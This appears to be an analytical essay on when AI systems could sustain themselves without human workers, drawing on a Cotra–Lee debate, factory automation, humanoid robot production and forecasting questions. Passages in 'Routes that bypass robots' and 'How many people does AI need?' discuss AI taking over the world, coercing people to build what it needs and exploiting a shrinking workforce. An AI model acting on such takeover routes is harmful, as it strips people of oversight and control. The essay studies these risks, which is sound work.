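RepRap makes parts but can't assemble them. Highly automated factories are better at assembly but rely on other factories for many of their parts. Their owners call them "lights-out" or "dark" factories because the machines can work without lighting. The Japanese company FANUC has the best-known one. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* reports that by 2003 FANUC's robots were building about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to a month.

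At that rate, the factory makes about 1,500 robots in a month. That is impressive, but the robots did not make everything in the factory that built them, and people can do the maintenance before and after such a short period. Freitas and Zachary report that when FANUC announced the original plant in 1980, it planned to employ 100 supervisory staff. The company expected to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce, which would save an owner a lot of money but is far from self-sufficiency.

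In highly automated factories, people mostly do the work that varies. At a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands, nine people work with 128 robot arms, according to La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados*. They check quality, deal with arms that fail or need calibration, and adapt the production lines to new models. La Gaceta also reports that nobody works inside the production area of Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing. But SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts automation there at 81% and reports that people still supervise and maintain the machines.

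People can also run a plant from outside it. For their Xinhua report *探访“黑灯工厂”*, 武 and 洪 (2026) visited a Chinese ore-processing plant where robots inspect and clean the equipment, while staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. They also describe a plant in Shenyang where automated machine tools run around the clock. One worker there used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand.

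Most manufacturers are not trying to replace all their workers. Quality Magazine explains that frequent product changes and customised orders require human adaptability, so companies automate selected jobs and keep people for supervision, quality control and troubleshooting. Even the most automated factories therefore don't show what would happen if people left for good.

These cases also show how closure on Earth differs from closure on the Moon. The world's industries already make all their own parts and machines, so the input they can't make is human work. The formula for imported mass applies to labour too. If machines do 99% of the work, each hour of human work supports 100 hours in total. That would make an owner very rich, but if people spend that hour repairing jammed machines, the machines will eventually stop without them.

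### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's strongest doubt about the remaining human work concerns knowledge. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. Much of what the workers know is tacit, learned from experience and never written down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that a particular machine causes a defect unless it has certain settings. In NASA's terms, the factories would have lost information closure, even though every machine was still there.

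Cotra replies that developers could train AI systems on this work while the experts are still doing it, since automating it would be profitable. She adds that more capable AI systems might be able to work out missing knowledge by reading the textbooks and experimenting, even if they did the job badly at first.

The first reply depends on whether chip makers would profit. Lee suspects that they have already automated most routine tasks, and that replacing the remaining workers would save salaries without making a factory much faster. Cotra answers that the larger gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of them, can easily supply. Lee wonders whether such factories are so hard to build in America because Taiwanese expertise is difficult to transfer. If so, that helps Cotra's case, because it gives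 chip makers a strong reason to transfer the experts' knowledge to AI systems.

Relearning by experiment is a weaker reply, because AI systems can't speed up a physical process just by thinking faster. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that robots can learn from failures at work, but that robot time and human help for this are limited. If finding the right settings took 60 experiments in a row and each took a month, a factory would be out of action for five years, and the AI systems would have to rely on their existing chips until then. Better AI might need fewer experiments or run several at once, but learning the settings while the technicians were alive would be much safer.

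Lee's thought experiment is therefore a good objection to the idea that very intelligent AI would be self-sufficient as soon as it existed. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's forecast, which assumes that AI systems will already be doing these jobs.

### The last 1% of jobs

A chip factory also depends on a long chain of suppliers, some of which have much less to gain from automation. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, doubts that one could separate the chips and energy AI needs from the rest of the economy. Lee adds that even if robots did 99% of a job, someone would have to be there for the other 1%. Those people would be spread across the world, because a robot stuck in a Chilean mine needs help in Chile. He also lists logging, climbing telephone poles and threading cables through crawl spaces as jobs that would be hard to automate completely.

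Lee also expects companies to prefer cheap, specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to the floor, with a person who brings the parts and fixes the arm when it breaks. Many factories already work this way, and the arrangement could raise output for decades without ever eliminating the need for human workers.

Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over these scattered jobs. Companies automated arithmetic and chess with separate programs, but they automated conversation, essay writing and coding at about the same time, by training models on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. One robot model could then climb poles, load trucks and clear jams, so nobody would have to develop a machine for each job.

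The comparison with language models is reasonable, but robots have much less data to learn from, and those tested in unfamiliar homes still fail at nearly half of their tasks. A better reply to Collier is that AI systems would not need most of the present economy. Without people to support, they would not have to grow food, make clothes or run hospitals. They could also redesign their equipment to use fewer materials and suppliers, as the NASA team did when it reduced its factory to 18 elements. They would still need mines, power lines and chip factories, but robots would have fewer jobs to learn.

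### Routes that bypass robots

AI systems might not need robots for all of this work if people did it for them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Such AI systems would not be self-sufficient, because they would stop if the people died. But a lack of good robots would not guarantee safety. Cotra warns that AI could still take over the world while it depended on people for physical work, or could coerce some of them into building what it needed to become self-sufficient.

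A more radical route would rely on biology. Cotra thinks that highly intelligent AI systems could direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In the long run, she imagines AI running on something like bacteria, which would use common elements such as carbon and oxygen and replicate within hours. If this happened, AI could become self-sufficient before humanoid robots could reliably do household chores such as loading a dishwasher.

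Bacteria make all their own parts despite being microscopic, and Jones and colleagues note that a few species live on little more than minerals. But bacteria don't run AI models, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials without help. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are nowhere near making one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution eventually, though it might take decades. Until then, its experiments would depend on laboratories, chips and electricity, and on the people or robots that keep them running.

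## Which signs would show that self-sufficiency is near?

In their 2026 debate, Cotra said the first self-sufficient AI population will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. In the essay that proposed the milestone, Cotra wrote that such a population might exist within five years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

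Lee gave a chance of over 90% that AI will still depend on people in ten years, while Cotra gave perhaps 45%. Waiting to see who is right would be slow. If AI still depends on people then, the result will favour Lee by only about two to one. If AI has become self-sufficient, the result will favour Cotra by more than five to one, but it will come too late to serve as a warning. Collier, the moderator, therefore got them to name things that observers could check within two or three years.

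### Brains or bodies?

Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from disagreement about why today's humanoids do so little useful work. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. Lee would not be surprised if AI were good enough within ten years, but he expects that there will be too few robot bodies and that they won't be good enough. Today's robot hands are much cruder than human ones, and a prototype that needs repair after a few days can't compete with a human body that works for decades.

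Remote control can separate the two problems, because a person controls the robot's body. On RoboDojo's real robots, experts who steered the arms completed every task, while the best policy succeeded in 12.8% of trials. Binder (2026) makes a similar argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, noting that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is strong evidence for Cotra's view of the tasks that simple grippers can do. It doesn't address Lee's point about durability, since a robot can pass a remote-control test and break down the next day.

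They also disagree about how long it would take to make enough robots. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid with all the necessary abilities to a fleet of 100 million or a billion. When Cotra asks whether he would extrapolate if production of such robots doubled every year, he says he would for manufacturing costs, which fall predictably as output grows, but not for repairs. If makers build 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have built about 100 million by the end of 2036. That would be just fast enough for Cotra's forecast, but only if the trend starts with today's humanoids, whereas Lee would start it with a prototype that nobody has built yet.

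Cotra's date also depends on AI speeding up its own development. She told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI in the early 2030s to beat the best human experts at anything they can do remotely from a computer. Such systems could use human labour to build robots, and perhaps a year or two later those robots could run the chip factories. Planned Obsolescence adds that AI would by then need far less data to learn physical skills. Her forecast is therefore compatible with slow progress in robotics over the next few years, which makes it hard to test early. But she would push back her date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated completely.

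### How many people does AI need?

Cotra most wants to track how many people it takes to sustain the current AI population, from chip engineers to miners. Nobody has counted them, but she guesses there are tens of millions, and Lee doesn't dispute that.

Cotra's forecast implies that this number will fall to zero in about a decade. Even to fall from 20 million to 2,000 in that time, it would have to halve every nine months. A few years of decline at that rate would be very hard to reconcile with Lee's forecast, which would be supported if the number stayed in the millions.

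This calculation is misleading unless the AI population is held fixed. If the population grows tenfold while each AI system needs 80% less human work, the number of people needed doubles, even though each system depends on people much less. The number could also rise because AI makes human workers more useful. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing people, before robots replace them. Roughly, individual workers would become twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. These are guesses, but they show that factories could be hiring while AI was taking over their management.

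Cotra also suggests a weaker milestone, an AI population that directs only about a thousand unskilled people by earpiece while millions of robots do the rest. Lee thinks the scattered jobs that robots can't finish would take tens of millions of people. He adds that if a thousand workers were enough, AI wouldn't need people at all, because it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

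The number of workers AI still needs matters because it affects how easily AI could take power against people's wishes. Tens of millions of workers in many countries could stop a takeover by refusing to work, if they realised what was happening. Cotra warns that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. A fall from a million workers to a thousand could raise this risk more than a fall from a thousand to none.

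### How much of the work do machines do?

Cotra also proposes mapping every step in producing chips and electricity and recording whether a person or a machine does it. The result could be expressed as a share of working hours, for example. She and Lee know of no such map, even for TSMC's factories, so there is no current figure for this indicator. Her forecast implies that machines should take over more of the steps in the next few years, and if they don't, she will expect everything to take longer.

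A rise from 95% to 99% would not persuade Lee that self-sufficiency is near, because he already expects companies to pair specialised machines with people who do the remaining work, and then to expand the whole system, including the people.

Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the industry needed more workers. Machines would do 95% of the tasks, yet the industry would employ as many people as before. Binder expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by the time output has grown that much. That is plausible for jobs that every factory needs, but less so for rare repairs on old equipment.

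### Are humanoids the sign to watch?

Lee sees humanoids as the key sign because they could do this leftover work. If companies bought more and more humanoids that could directly replace human workers, he could imagine robots reaching 100% after a decade or so. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people were still essential. Cotra accepts that humanoids may be special, but she counts any automation of the production chain, whatever the machine looks like.

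Lee is right that the last 1% of the work is the better test of self-sufficiency, but a robot doesn't need a human shape to do that work. A robot on wheels could carry parts and unload trucks, though it couldn't climb a telephone pole. Brooks predicts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that within 15 years people will use the word "humanoid" for machines with wheels, simple grippers, and one, two or three arms. The number of robots that can change jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace would be a better sign that self-sufficiency is near than the number of robots with legs.

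The available counts cover only humanoids, and even these differ. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000 shipped in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that makers produced about 16,000 that year, and *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (Wiley Industry News, 2026) reports over 20,000. The latest figures, from the firm Counterpoint, show that makers shipped more than 16,000 between July and September 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026).

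Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than triple those of a year earlier, so he should arguably be a little less confident already. But most of these robots do nothing that would help AI sustain itself. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for that half-year:

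| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Research and producing training data | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Only about 3,900 of roughly 22,000 humanoids went to factories and logistics. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another firm, Smart Analytics Global, which puts "industrial and commercial applications" at over 70%. Both figures could be right if Smart Analytics Global counts a robot that greets shoppers as commercial. IT之家 reports that visitor services drove most of the growth in the third quarter, and that factory and warehouse projects were still trials. AgiBot alone expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Repeat orders from factories would be much better evidence against Lee than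 deployments in theme parks.

### How fast could robot production grow?

Humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025. If that trend continued, production would reach about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection because the trend starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They instead consider what could happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand was almost unlimited.

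Building factories would cause the initial delay. A new one takes six to nine months at best in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire output of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

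Reducer makers can expand, though. Denain and Rivière think that if the jump in demand came at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly build 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If production reached ten million a year and kept rising, the world could have 100 million humanoids by 2036. Production limits therefore don't rule out Cotra's date, but the calculation depends on the leap in ability that Lee doubts.

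It also leaves out robots that build more robots. Binder estimates how fast they could multiply, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his model, he replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest the economy could grow by reinvesting its output. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have no workers. The automated economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested half of its output.

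The start would be slower, since few of the necessary robots exist. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought also expects physical industry to take off more slowly than AI software. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

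Binder's calculation gives good reason to doubt that a shortage of machinery would hold AI back for decades after it could do all the work. But it assumes AI that can already do every job, so it is no evidence that such AI will arrive soon. It also assumes 2017 production methods, which could make the estimate too low, because engineers would redesign factories for robots.

### Price, working life and repair

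Prices are the easiest part of a robot's cost to find. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell the full-size Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. To do that, the robot would have to match a person's speed and last at least 1,000 hours or so.

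Makers rarely publish how long their humanoids last. Figure reported 1,250 hours of work at BMW, but not how often parts failed. Without these figures, a buyer can't work out what an hour of robot work costs:

$$\text{cost per hour}=\frac{\text{price}}{\text{working life}}+\frac{\text{cost of a repair}}{\text{hours between repairs}}$$

Lee's example of a useless robot is one that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Suppose it costs $30,000, works for 10,000 hours in total, and needs a $1,000 repair after every 168 hours. Each hour of its work would then cost about $9, not counting electricity. Halving the number of repairs would save $3 an hour, compared with $1.50 from halving the robot's price.

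Even without these savings, the robot would be much cheaper than a worker paid $30 an hour if it were as fast. So Lee may be wrong that nobody would buy a robot that breaks down every week. But a million such robots working continuously would need about a million repairs a week, and if people did those repairs, AI would be no closer to doing without people. A low cost per hour is a misleading sign of self-sufficiency unless human repair time is also falling.

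Lee says he would pay particular attention to cost and repairability, so good figures for both would probably change his view more than Cotra's, since Cotra already thinks robot bodies are the smaller problem. Lee adds that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands improve over time, but there is no agreed way to score them. Counting moving parts would be a poor substitute. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, which allow more kinds of movement but also leave more to break. Brooks, who has built robots for decades, wrote in September 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

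His main argument is that developers are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to teach humanoids manual skills from videos of people at work, which record movement but not touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

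Supporters of learning from video point out that AI mastered speech, images and text by training on huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers first had to put those data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Nobody has comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

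One reader objected that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Others suggested that robots could use different sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, much as driverless cars use lidar. Brooks doesn't dispute this, since his criticism is of training with ordinary cameras alone.

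The best evidence against Brooks came a few months later, when Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's household tasks without force sensors. Brooks had cited those tasks as examples of what humanoids would need to do. But the robots succeeded only about half the time, and the work was in view of their cameras. Cameras are little help in Brooks's example of reaching into a bag and recognising objects by feel, or when a robot has to find a loose connector behind a panel, so touch may matter more for repairs than for housework.

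Testers could find out whether robot hands are good enough by having skilled people control them during a set of repairs, including some out of sight. If the operators succeeded at close to normal speed and the hands lasted for thousands of hours, Lee would lose one of his main arguments. If they failed, better AI alone would not solve the problem, and more money might not either. Cotra wonders whether $100 million would buy a great hand, or whether nobody knows how to build one.

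### What happens when something unexpected goes wrong?

The last indicator is how often robots handle unfamiliar situations without new training or human help. Figure's 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes is among the best recent results for housework. No similar result exists for power stations or chip factories, where mistakes could be much more serious than in housework.

Steady improvement would support Cotra's forecast, but Lee would want to know how robots handle the rarest problems. He cites driverless cars, saying that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. In a factory with 10,000 unusual events a year, the same improvement would cut the number the robots couldn't handle from 100 to one. If nobody were left to help, that one could still stop production for good.

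Success rates on the first attempt can also make robots look less capable than they are. If AI can learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error, as Cotra expects, an AI population could survive many failed attempts to repair a machine, provided it succeeded before its spare parts ran out. A one-attempt test would not measure this ability, so testers should also record how long the robots take to recover from failures and how much they break in the process.

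### Forecasting questions with physical criteria

Several public forecasting questions concern robots doing complete physical jobs. In June 2026, 19 forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* estimated that robots would be able to do this without help by August 2030. In early December, 16 Metaculus forecasters expected that by August 2032 general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house by themselves. Both dates fall within Cotra's ten years, though each rests on few forecasts.

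Lee could accept both dates without changing his mind, because people could still be doing essential work in both supply chains. The computer's parts would come from existing factories and the house's timber from a sawmill. But a robot that built a whole house would have to use many tools and cope with mistakes, so the house question is a much better test of general ability than a count of robots sold.

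Metaculus forecasters give an 80% chance that an organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project would support Cotra's view that production can grow quickly, but the planned factories might never be built, or they might produce robots that break every week.

Whether production has reached a milestone can depend on how "humanoid" is defined. *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?*, on the prediction site Manifold, counts only two-legged robots with hands that are between 1.25 and 3 metres tall and weigh 25 to 500 kilograms. Each must be able to work for an hour without external power, lift a 5-kilogram box off the floor and walk 10 metres with it. These criteria exclude AgiBot's wheeled G series, which Counterpoint counts as humanoid and Unitree says should not be. Production could therefore pass 100,000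 by Counterpoint's count but not by Manifold's. Neither count would include a wheeled repair robot without a human shape, even if it could keep a power station running.
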